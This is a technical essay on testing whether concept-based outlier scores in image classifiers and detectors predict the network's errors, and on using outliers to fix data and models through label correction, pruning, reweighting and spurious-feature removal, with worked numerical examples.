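People who build vision systems care about unusual representations mainly when the network is also more likely to get those images wrong. Mikriukov and colleagues assume this link, but leave open whether concept-level outliers coincide with the model's errors. Related methods give partial answers, and anyone with labelled images can test this directly.

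### Setting up the test

1. Choose labelled images that the network didn't train on, since a network gets most of its training images right.
2. Correct the masks and labels. A wrong label can make an image an outlier and also make a correct answer count as an error, which creates a link where there is none.
3. Decide what counts as an error, and record for each instance whether the network made one.
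4. Compute the outlier scores, using other images to choose the layer and settings.
5. Calculate the AUROC to see how well the outlier score ranks errors above correct answers.
6. Do the same for the network's confidence, and check which errors each ranking finds.
7. Repeat the comparison among objects of similar size and visibility.

Mikriukov and colleagues took their MS COCO images from the validation set, so the images are suitable for testing the two detectors. They are less suitable for the four classifiers because ImageNet has no general "person" class, and the photograph of a hand therefore has no correct label.

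A classifier makes an error when its top prediction differs from the label. For a detector, a common rule counts an object as found if a predicted box has the right category and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box. But a LoCE describes all the cars in a photograph together, while a detector can find some and miss others. If it has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each car, it will miss at least one of ten cars 65 per cent of the time. Counting any miss as an error would therefore make crowded photographs errors almost regardless of their vectors, so it's better to use photographs with a single instance of the concept.

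A test based on LoCEs can't cover false detections, because an object that isn't there has no mask. For example, the roof window that Heydari and colleagues' detector mistook for a car would get no "car" vector. PCX starts from the prediction, so it could score the window.

For missed objects, object size is a more useful baseline than confidence. The detector may have produced a box around the object and discarded it because its confidence was below the threshold. In that case, confidence predicts the miss perfectly because it caused the miss.

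A LoCE also contains information about the object's true category and outline, which confidence doesn't. Someone who has both can check the network's answer directly. A high AUROC would therefore support the assumption that outliers are hard for the network, and suggest which kinds of images to worry about, but it wouldn't provide a warning system for new images. Such a system would have to compare each object with others of its predicted category, using a mask from a segmentation model. PCX and sparse autoencoders need no masks, so they are easier to compare with confidence.

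### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and the 50 images with the highest outlier scores include 15 of these errors. The precision is 15/50, or 30 per cent, which is three times the base rate of 10 per cent, and the recall is 15/100, or 15 per cent. A random set of 50 images would contain about five errors and would be very unlikely to contain 15. Still, with only 50 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the precision runs from about 19 to 44 per cent.

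Suppose the 50 instances with the lowest confidence contain 30 errors. If these include all 15 errors from the outlier list, checking the outlier list as well would find no new errors. The outlier score can help only if its list contains errors that are missing from an equally long list of low-confidence instances.

Even then, it may not be worth using. Say the two lists share ten images, five of them errors:

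| Images checked | Number of images | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| highest outlier scores | 50 | 15 |
| lowest confidence | 50 | 30 |
| both lists together | 90 | 40 |
| lowest confidence, longer list | 90 | 36 |

The outlier list adds ten errors to the 30 already found, but it also adds 40 images to check. Checking the next 40 images on the confidence list instead would have added six errors, so using the outlier score gains four. If those next 40 images on the confidence list had contained twelve errors, checking them would have been better than using the outlier score.

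AUROC can be low even when a ranking is useful. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 instances, and 15 of them are among the 50 highest-ranked outliers, three times as many as in a random list of 50. If the other 85 errors are spread randomly over the remaining 950 instances, the AUROC is only 0.56. It therefore makes sense to report both the AUROC and the number of errors in a top-ranked list of realistic length.

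*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) offers a good template, although its experiments use SCAN, a set of text commands, instead of images. It reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which for a random ranking equals the error rate (0.10 in the example). To test for chance, it shuffles the scores among the examples while leaving the errors in place. It also plots the share of all errors found by checking the top 5, 10, 20 per cent and so on of the ranking. Plotting the same curve for confidence would show at which list lengths, if any, the outlier score finds more errors.

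### Checking for size and occlusion

Small objects are harder to recognise and also tend to have noisier concept vectors, so size alone could produce a good AUROC. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 objects are small and account for 70 errors, while the other 700 account for 30. A score that only separates small objects from large ones would have an AUROC of 0.72 overall, but 0.5 within each size group, the same as guessing. The analyst should calculate the AUROC separately for small, medium and large objects, or test whether adding the outlier score improves a simple model that already uses mask area to predict errors.

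*Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) tests whether box size explains the improvement from its new score, which detects when a model has drawn a box around the wrong object. The new score reached AUROCs of 0.829, 0.848 and 0.858 for three models. Adding a simple small-box score to the baseline gave 0.797, 0.805 and 0.822, so size doesn't explain the whole improvement. For very narrow targets, however, the new score did worse than the baseline, by 0.032 on both everyday photographs and remote-sensing images.

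To control for occlusion, someone has to judge how much of each object is visible, perhaps on a three-step scale from "all" to "less than half". If the AUROC falls to 0.5 within each visibility group, the outliers do predict errors, but no better than a person's rating of visibility. They may still be useful if nobody has time to rate the images. The photograph of a hand is an outlier because most of the person is missing, and controlling for visibility removes that effect, so the results are worth reporting both with and without the control.

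Schwalbe and colleagues found that concept vectors outline some objects much worse on certain backgrounds. If a network's answers also get worse on those backgrounds, the background could account for both the outlier scores and the errors.

### Strange but correct, ordinary but wrong

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* compares accuracy on outliers with accuracy on other images. The researchers trained 50 copies of a small classifier, ResNet-20, on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, with heavy random noise added during training. They counted an image as an outlier if its nearest-neighbour distance was above a threshold that about 1 per cent of the reference images exceed. The table gives the ranges for the four copies they examined closely.

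| Test images | Share of outliers (%) | Accuracy on outliers (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6 | 69–83 | 94–96 |
| simulated, without noise | 48–92 | 92–98 | 83–100 |
| real | 16–32 | 52–78 | 76–92 |
| real, from a steeper angle | 82–96 | 25–80 | 36–100 |

The researchers conclude that outlier detection can't replace measuring performance. This is right for comparisons between collections. The simulated images without noise had far more outliers than the real images from a similar angle, but the networks classified the simulated images more accurately.

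Within a collection, the results are more encouraging. On the noisy simulated images, the error rate was 3.6 to 7 times as high for outliers as for the other images. On the real images from a similar angle, it was 1.6 to 2.7 times as high. On the images without noise, though, one copy did better on the outliers than on the rest.

The link was also too weak for outliers to identify most errors. One copy of the network misclassified 435 of the 10,000 noisy images. Only 28 of these were among its 162 outliers, so about 94 per cent of the errors were on images that weren't outliers. The network classified the other 134 outliers correctly.

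These results come closest to the test that Mikriukov and colleagues propose, but they concern whole radar images rather than concepts outlined in photographs. The 10,000 noisy images are versions of only 539 originals, so the outliers may come from a few of those. The researchers also did not check whether they could have found the same errors using the model's confidence alone.

*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) starts from the errors and compares the worst-predicted samples with the rest. The worst tenth of the predictions accounted for 39.7 per cent of the total error. These samples lay 0.83 standard deviations further from their nearest training neighbours than the others did. If the distances in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, this gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72. The model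 predicts a quantity from satellite features and doesn't recognise objects, so the figure only suggests what a moderately useful distance score might achieve.

Outliers and errors are only loosely linked because ResNet-20's classifier uses a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, so some directions in that layer affect the choice between two classes and others don't. Suppose the layer has two values, and the network classifies an image as a truck when the first is positive and as a car when it is negative. Ordinary trucks lie near (3, 0) and ordinary cars near (−3, 0). A truck at (3, 8) is an outlier, but the network's confidence is the same as for an ordinary truck. Such a truck might have an odd paint job that changes only the second value.

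The model misclassifies a truck at (−3, 0) with high confidence. The truck lies in the middle of the cars, so a score that pools the classes, or compares the image with its predicted class, will rate it as typical. A score that compares it with other trucks will flag it, but this requires already knowing that it is a truck. This score can also miss frequent errors, such as the cats in cartons, because they have close neighbours with the same label.

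The analyst can look for both kinds of failure by dividing the test images into four groups, based on whether the outlier score is high or low and whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Images with high scores and right answers show which kinds of unusual input the model can handle. Images with low scores and wrong answers deserve a closer look. The most useful are those the model also answered with high confidence, because neither the outlier ranking nor the confidence ranking would have found them.

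### Detecting failures from concepts

Some methods use concepts to detect errors without measuring how far an image lies from others. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) introduced one called ORCA, which uses CLIP. A language model first lists K visual attributes for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel. CLIP then scores the image against the attributes of all classes, and ORCA keeps the K best matches. If they all belong to "camel", the prediction is probably right, whereas a mixture of camel, horse and dog attributes suggests a mistake.

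The simpler version of ORCA uses the share of the top K attributes that belong to the predicted class as its confidence. The other version, ORCA-R, gives more weight to attributes near the top:

wᵢ = log(1 + rᵢ) / Σⱼ log(1 + rⱼ)

Here rᵢ is K for the best match, K − 1 for the next, and so on down to 1 for the last. With K = 4, the weights are about 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14. If three of the four attributes belong to "camel" and the third-ranked one belongs to "horse", the simpler version gives a confidence of 0.75 and ORCA-R gives 0.77. If the horse attribute ranks first, ORCA-R's value falls to 0.66, while the simpler version's stays at 0.75.

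The table compares ORCA-R with CLIP's usual confidence, both using the same image network (ViT-B/32). The last two columns show how many errors would go unnoticed at a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of correct answers. EuroSAT and RESISC45 contain satellite and aerial images.

| Collection | AUROC, confidence (%) | AUROC, ORCA-R (%) | Errors accepted, confidence (%) | Errors accepted, ORCA-R (%) |
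|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 58.7 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 83.4 | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | 79.4 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| EuroSAT | 76.4 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 71.3 |
| RESISC45 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 76.5 |

ORCA-R did better on every collection, but mostly by a little, and both methods accepted more than half of the errors. ORCA-R also makes its own predictions, so the two methods were tested on different errors, and the comparison isn't quite the one an analyst needs. On EuroSAT, for example, its accuracy was 50 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for ordinary CLIP. On ImageNet, averaging each class's attribute scores and then using ordinary confidence gave the same accuracy as ORCA-R, 63.2 per cent, and an AUROC of 80.8, so the ranking itself added almost nothing there.

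The individual cases are more interesting than the averages. CLIP confidently classified a ship next to a road as a car. The best-matching attributes came from different classes, including "four wheels" for cars and "trailer" for trucks, and this mixture lowered ORCA's confidence. Chhetri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which medical images got confident labels although the usual features of the class were almost inactive. A concept-based score is most likely to add information beyond the model's confidence for errors like these.

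Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, compared the two kinds of score on the same predictions. They adapted MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, to cancer and trained sparse autoencoders on six of its layers. Failed outlines of prostate tumours had fewer active features, and those features were more weakly active. A classifier trained on features from successful and failed cases had an AUROC of 73.6 per cent on scans from a collection not used to train it. Four confidence measures scored between 48.0 and 53.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from chance.

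This is good evidence that the layers contain information about errors that the output lacks. However, the classifier was trained on labelled failures, which an outlier score doesn't use. Features from deep layers worked better than those from early layers, and all six layers together worked best, so testing a single layer could miss part of the signal.

The number of active features might also work as a much simpler score. On the unseen scans, it differed between successes and failures by about 1.2 standard deviations. If both groups followed normal distributions of equal width, this would give an AUROC of about 80 per cent, higher than the trained classifier's. The real distributions may have other shapes, but counting active features is so easy that it should be one of the baselines.

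### From single outliers to slices

An analyst needs more than one misclassified hand to show that a network is bad at hands. The evidence should come from a slice, a group of images that share a property and on which the model errs unusually often. The analyst can use the outlier ranking to find a candidate property, then test it on new images. If the network misclassifies 10 per cent of images of people overall but 8 of 20 new photographs of hands, chance is a poor explanation. The true error rate for hands could still be anywhere from about 22 to 61 per cent.

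The images must be new because a search through many groups is likely to find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose an analyst divides 1,000 images into 50 clusters of 20, and the network's true error rate is 10 per cent in every cluster. There is still an 89 per cent chance that at least one cluster will contain five or more errors.

Slice-discovery methods, such as the well-known early example Domino (2022), automate the search. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes Domino as grouping images that are similar in CLIP's latent space and that the model gets wrong in similar ways, then looking for text that matches each group. Because the text is matched using CLIP and not the analysed model, it may not describe why that model failed.

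CB-SLICE avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts such as "lake background" and then computes the class from those predictions alone. The method takes the validation images that the model got wrong and looks for the concepts that most affect the answer:

T = (1 − c) D(y₀ ‖ y) + c D(y₁ ‖ y)

Here c is the predicted probability of the concept, and y is the model's distribution over the classes. y₀ and y₁ are the distributions the model would give if the concept were certainly absent or certainly present, and D measures how much two distributions differ. CB-SLICE then uses a Gaussian mixture model to cluster the misclassified images by their predictions for the highest-scoring concepts. To explain a cluster, it finds the concepts that would most alter an image's membership in the cluster if they changed.

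The filter could miss concepts that the model predicts wrongly with high confidence. If the model is almost certain of a concept, c is close to 1 and y₁ is close to y, so T is small even if removing the concept would reverse the answer.

Researchers usually evaluate these methods on datasets with known problem groups. In Waterbirds, most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, so the problem groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. For each known group, Precision@10 is the share of the best-matching slice's ten most characteristic images that belong to the group. The second number in each cell below is the share of the whole slice that belongs to the group. HiBug2 is a 2025 method that examines combinations of attributes. All three methods analysed the same type of concept bottleneck model.

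| Collection | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

CB-SLICE has the highest values throughout, but it has an advantage because it clusters only the images the model misclassified. If a known group makes up 5 per cent of a collection but 40 per cent of the errors, about 40 per cent of a random selection of errors will already belong to that group. Konforti and colleagues themselves think this focus on errors probably explains the better results. Giving every method only the misclassified images would show how much the concepts contribute.

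Methods also score well on these tests by finding problems that the researchers already knew about. The evidence that they find new problems consists of examples. In one slice, the model mistook land birds for water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size", which applies mostly to water birds in this collection. The model classified about 80 per cent of land birds on water correctly, so an unusual background alone usually wasn't enough to cause an error.

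CB-SLICE needs labelled concepts and a concept bottleneck model, so its slices may not apply to an ordinary network already in use. An analyst with such a network can instead cluster its outliers, collect new images for each cluster and measure the network's error rate on them.

That approach can miss errors caused by rare combinations of ordinary concepts. In CelebA, the model misclassified a group of blond men although it had recognised the relevant concepts correctly. Men with blond hair and no big nose made up about 1.5 per cent of the male images, while the same combination was common among women. Neither the hair nor the nose in such a picture has to be an outlier for its own concept. It therefore also helps to count how often pairs of concepts occur together in each class and measure the error rate for the rarest pairs.

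## How to use outliers to improve the data and the model

The right fix depends on why an image is an outlier, so tests to identify the cause come before any change to the data.

### Correct masks and labels

Redrawing a faulty mask fixes the outlier ranking but has no effect on a classifier, because classifiers don't train on masks. It can improve a detector or segmentation model that learned from the same masks, if someone retrains it.

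Correcting labels in the training set changes what the network learns, but in the test set it changes only the measured accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong. The network gives the true category for 30 of these images, repeats the wrong label for 10 and gives another wrong answer for the other 10. After the labels are corrected, 30 more answers count as correct and 10 no longer do, so the accuracy rises by two percentage points although the network is the same. An analyst who corrects the training and test labels together could mistake this gain for a benefit of retraining.

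How much correcting training labels can help depends on the pattern of the errors. Myrtakis and colleagues cite earlier work in which mislabelling 20 per cent of the images lowered test accuracy by up to about 20 per cent when the errors mostly went from one class to one other. Robust models tolerate random errors much better than errors of this kind. The drop in accuracy comes from all the errors together, so correcting only the few in an outlier list will help less.

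One-directional errors tend to come in groups, like the tigers labelled "tiger cat". If the analyst corrects only the 50 highest-ranked of 300 such tigers, the network will still train on 250 wrong labels. New labels based on the network's own predictions are also risky, because retraining may reinforce its mistakes.

### Why deleting all outliers is a mistake

Removal suits images that nobody can correct, such as a damaged file or a photograph that shows none of the categories. Deleting everything at the top of the ranking takes no further work, but it also removes rare, valid images. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs of people includes 40 close-ups of hands, and the 50 highest-ranked outliers are 20 faulty images and 30 of these close-ups. Deleting all 50 would remove only 5 per cent of the collection but three-quarters of the close-ups.

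Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured what such images are worth. They say that a network memorises a training image if it gets the image right only because it trained on it:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

A photograph's score is 0.8 if networks classify it correctly 95 per cent of the time after training on it and 15 per cent otherwise. Because training a new set of networks for every image would take far too long, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which contains small images in 100 classes. They trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the images. For every image, they then compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't.

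About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing equally many random images. Feldman and Zhang inspected the highly memorised images and found both atypical and mislabelled ones. The mislabelled images presumably contributed little or nothing to accuracy, so the atypical ones probably contributed more than the average for the group.

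A second experiment, on CIFAR-100, shows which test images are classified less accurately after the removal. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these test images depended this strongly on only one training image. They then trained 100 networks on the full training set and 100 without the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2 per cent of the set.

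| Test images | Accuracy with the training images (%) | Accuracy without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all 10,000 | 76.06 | 73.52 |
| the 888 in the pairs | 72.14 | 45.38 |

Almost all of the drop in accuracy was on the 888 images. The drop would probably be smaller on new photographs, because Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on these test images. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those showed visually similar objects from different series.

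Retraining only the last layer would have hidden this effect. When Feldman and Zhang tried this, using features from a network that had seen every image, only 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. They conclude that a trained network already places memorised images close to others of their class before the last layer. An unusual training image may therefore look ordinary in the latent space of a network that trained on it. To avoid this, an analyst can split the collection in half, train a network on each half and score each image with the network that didn't train on it.

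Removing atypical images can sometimes help. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) describes a simulation in which each of two classes is a single noisy, bell-shaped cluster. A simple classifier trained on all the points did badly, but discarding the points it misclassified and training a new classifier on the rest improved the accuracy. This makes sense because a class with a single cluster has no rare sub-concepts to lose. Photographs of people do contain rare sub-concepts, which deleting atypical images could remove. There may also be little to gain from deleting them, since Myrtakis and colleagues cite several studies in which unusual training examples did little harm to overall accuracy.

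### Keep the easy images or the hard ones?

Data pruning, or training on a selected part of a collection, often removes typical images and keeps outliers. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) grouped ImageNet photographs into clusters in the latent space of a network trained without labels. They then discarded the 20 per cent of photographs closest to their nearest cluster centre, or prototype. Training on the rest gave about the same accuracy as training on everything. The discarded images were highly similar to each other, while those farthest from the prototypes looked like idiosyncratic outliers.

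Whether keeping the hard examples helps depends on how much data there is. Sorscher and colleagues analysed a simple linear classifier that learns from examples labelled by another linear classifier, the "teacher". An example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between the teacher's two classes. Keeping the hard examples gave better results than keeping a random selection when there were many examples for each of the classifier's weights, but worse results when there were few, in which case keeping the easy ones was best. Hard examples help to place the boundary exactly, which is useful only once easy examples have shown roughly where it lies. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal.

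The classifier's teacher never makes mistakes, so none of the hard examples is mislabelled. In real datasets, many hard images have wrong labels, and keeping only the hard images would raise the proportion of wrong labels. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) includes the quality of the label source in its theory. Keeping the hard examples beat a random selection of the same size only when the data were plentiful and the label source was good. This is another reason to correct the labels before using outlier scores to select data.

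The ranking also has to be accurate. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, if the ranking's boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24 per cent of a large collection brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 per cent. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more generally that score-based pruning is unsuitable when 30 per cent of the data or less is kept.

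Later results for such small selections are mixed. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) scores each image by combining its difficulty with how uncertain the network is about it early in training. Using this score to remove half of CIFAR-10 did not lower accuracy and cut total training time by 35.5 per cent. Removing 90 per cent of ImageNet lowered accuracy from 73.1 to 60.0 per cent, a large loss, but much smaller than with earlier methods. When 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, the method removed nearly all of the mislabelled images first.

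In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) proves that keeping only a small set of the hardest examples can be optimal when the examples vastly outnumber the dimensions of the data. With P examples and N dimensions, the best strategy is to keep the 2N hardest. The test error then shrinks in proportion to N/P, rather than √(N/P) as with common training methods on the full data. For a million examples in 100 dimensions, that means keeping 200 examples, and N/P is 0.0001 while √(N/P) is 0.01. However, the proof assumes that difficulty varies along a single direction, so it doesn't provide a rule for how many photographs to keep.

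Good average accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on rare images. *RCAP* (2026) criticises two leading methods that select new training images during training for ignoring accuracy on the worst group and doing badly on harder or smaller groups. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning with any of the scores they tested increased class imbalance, which lowered accuracy until they partly rebalanced the classes. Anyone who prunes a dataset should therefore count the images left in each class and each known sub-concept.

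The pruning results mostly support removing near-identical typical images if training is too expensive. They don't support removing valid outliers from a large collection. In a very small collection, leaving out the hardest images may help, but it also means giving up on the rare cases they represent.

### Split or merge an ambiguous category

If labellers disagree because a category is too broad, more images won't resolve the disagreement. An analyst could instead split MS COCO's "truck" into vans, pickups and semi-trailers, or merge ImageNet's "laptop" and "notebook". Splitting a category requires someone to relabel all of its images, and each new category has fewer training images than the old one.

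The change also makes the accuracy before and after hard to compare, because a network that calls a pickup a van is wrong under the new labels but not under the old ones. To compare the two networks, the analyst has to convert the new answers back into the old categories. The fairer way is to add up the probabilities within each old category before choosing the top answer. Suppose the new network gives "pickup" a probability of 0.3, "van" 0.25, "semi-trailer" 0.05 and "car" 0.4. Its top answer is "car", but the three kinds of truck add up to 0.6, so the converted answer is "truck".

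### Collect rare objects and vary their backgrounds

When a valid object is rare, it makes sense to collect more photographs of it. The CIFAR-100 pairs suggest that even one suitable training image can help a network recognise similar images. But the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, so 50 photographs of one three-wheeled truck may teach the network to recognise only that truck. Photographs of 50 different three-wheeled trucks, taken in different places, should be more useful.

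Collecting rare examples at random is slow. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a three-wheeler, 1,000 random photographs of vehicles have a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and finding 100 takes about 100,000 photographs. Searching for the object by name or for images similar to known examples is faster, but it tends to find the examples that look most like those the analyst already has. Adding many three-wheelers to the training data can also make the network more likely to mislabel other vehicles as three-wheelers, so its results on those vehicles need checking too.

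If the object is ordinary but its background is unusual, the analyst can paste objects onto new backgrounds. Choi and Lim found that ImageNet's turtles are mostly pictured on beaches, so here the analyst would create more underwater pictures. But if only turtles get new underwater backgrounds, the network may learn to recognize turtles by the water or by a visible cut-out edge. Pasting objects from several classes onto the same set of backgrounds makes both clues useless. Schwalbe and colleagues' background experiments do not show how well this works for the network itself, because they retrained only the concept vectors.

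### Give rare images more weight

Reweighting makes errors on some images count more during training. If a class has 392 photographs with a watermark and 8 without, giving each of the 8 a weight of 49 makes the two groups count equally. This needs no new images, but a wrong label among the 8 would also count 49 times as much. Just Train Twice gives more weight to images that an earlier network misclassified. These often include mislabelled images, so the method has the same weakness.

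Reweighting can also have almost no effect. If the network has memorised the 8 images, its loss on them is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by 49 still leaves it close to zero. Delzer and Bender (2026) ran into this problem in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their networks already classified all 32 images in a balanced retraining set correctly, so retraining on them changed little. Rare images that the networks hadn't trained on would have given them more to learn from.

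### Stop the network from using a spurious feature

A network can rely on a spurious feature, like the watermark on cartons, even when every label is correct. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting this. They divided each dataset into four groups, according to the image's class and whether it had the spurious feature, and applied these methods to the same biased networks:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equally many images from each group.
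- Group DRO retrains all layers and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
- P-ClArC removes the spurious feature's direction from the activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network and penalises it for being sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD generates altered images and adds some of them to the training set.

For P-ClArC, the analyst first needs a direction v for the feature. One good choice is the average activation of images with the watermark minus the average of images without it, using images of a single class so that the difference doesn't include the class itself. With v scaled to length one, the method replaces each activation a with:

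a′ = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz)

Here z is the average activation of images without the feature. If v is (0, 1), a is (3, 8) and z is (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). The first value stays the same, and the second becomes that of a typical image without a watermark. This does no harm unless the second value also contains other useful information, such as information that helps the network recognise cartons, which P-ClArC would remove too. P-ClArC also applies the change to every class, although a feature that is spurious for one class may belong to another, as water does for "lakeside".

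RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_class + λ(∇g · v)²

The gradient ∇g shows how the network's scores change with the activations, so the penalty is large if a small step along v changes the answer. The penalty can apply to only some classes, and λ sets its weight.

CFKD starts with a generator that changes a photograph just enough to change the network's prediction. Suppose it makes the watermark on a photograph of an unsmiling face bolder, and the network now classifies the face as smiling. A teacher, normally a human expert, sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the altered photograph is added to the training set with its original label. This creates examples of the rare combination that the network gets wrong.

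**The data** were deliberately scarce. Delzer and Bender used synthetic squares, two sets of face photographs, tissue samples and images of ovarian follicles. The spurious features were background brightness, watermark opacity, gender, a hospital's colour cast and follicle size. In the "symmetric" version of a dataset, 98 per cent of one class had the feature and 2 per cent of the other did. In the "asymmetric" version, half of one class had it and 2 per cent of the other did. Except for the follicle images, each version had 800 training images, with only 8 in each rare group. The follicle set was larger, with at least 93 training images per group.

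The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups before correction, in per cent, and how much each method changed it, in percentage points. The methods received the true group labels, except for CFKD, which doesn't use them.

| Dataset | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
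| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
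| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD gained an average of 19 percentage points, RR-ClArC 14, P-ClArC 11, Group DRO 7 and DFR 4. But only P-ClArC improved both average and worst-group accuracy on all nine datasets, though on symmetric "blond hair" its worst group improved by only about one image. On the asymmetric tissue samples, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered tissue images but couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

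The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the dataset, used in place of a human expert. This gave CFKD indirect help from many rare images that the other methods never saw. An expert could supply similar knowledge, but only if they can judge altered images reliably, which may be difficult for tissue samples. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

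DFR was at a disadvantage because its developers recommend retraining on images the network hasn't seen, and none were available. It did much better on the follicles, where it could use 93 images per group instead of 8. Its low average therefore reflects only how it performs when data is very scarce.

**Group labels** were a major obstacle for the other four methods. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that the network relied on, but they couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. For symmetric "smiling", SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, only 20 per cent of them correctly. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's average on the follicles fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent, which is worse than no correction. P-ClArC still improved the average on all five datasets with such labels, but it lowered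 the worst group's score on the asymmetric tissue samples.

Choosing the settings was also unreliable, because the validation sets contained only two images from each rare group. A network that is right on 40 per cent of such images has a 16 per cent chance of getting both right, so about 16 in 100 such networks would look perfect. With P-ClArC on asymmetric "blond hair", removing the feature after layer 1 scored best on the validation images, but removing it after layer 6 gave the best test result. Methods with few settings, such as Group DRO, are less prone to this problem because there are fewer networks to choose from.

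These results come from one biased ResNet-18 per dataset, so they aren't enough to rank the methods firmly. If someone can label the spurious feature in a few hundred images, P-ClArC is a sensible method to try first, since retraining usually takes only a minute or two. CFKD takes much longer, but it is worth using when rare images are almost impossible to collect and an expert can judge the altered ones. According to Delzer and Bender, it is also the only one of the five methods that can work when the rare groups are empty.

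### How to check that a repair worked

A lower outlier score is not evidence of a repair, since adding similar images to the collection is enough to lower it. The evidence has to come from the network's answers on images that played no part in the repair:

1. Before changing anything, set aside a test set and have people correct its labels without seeing any network's answers. It should include enough rare images to measure, and no near-duplicates of training images. Keep it fixed from then on.
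2. Use a separate validation set to choose the settings.
3. Train networks on the original data, the repaired data and a control version in which equally many random images have changed. Use the same training procedure and at least five random seeds for each.
4. Report the accuracy on the rare group, on the other images and overall.

A test set without rare images can't reveal the problem. Choi and Lim make this point about methods that look for bias in a network's errors. If every turtle in the test set is on a beach, a network that recognizes turtles only on beaches can still get a perfect score.

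The control should involve the same amount of change or work as the repair:

| Repair | Control |
|---|---|
| remove 50 outliers | remove 50 random images of the same class |
| check the labels of 200 outliers and correct the wrong ones | do the same for 200 random images |
| add 100 images of a rare object | add 100 ordinary images of the same category |
| paste 100 objects onto new backgrounds | paste them onto backgrounds of the usual kind |
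| give 50 outliers more weight | give 50 random images the same extra weight |

In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, removing random images caused most of the same loss, so the choice of which images to remove accounted for only 0.8 points.

Training with several seeds matters most when measuring accuracy on the rare group. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on the whole test set and 1.4 points on the 888 affected images. With five seeds for each version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.2 points on the whole test set and 0.9 points on the affected images.

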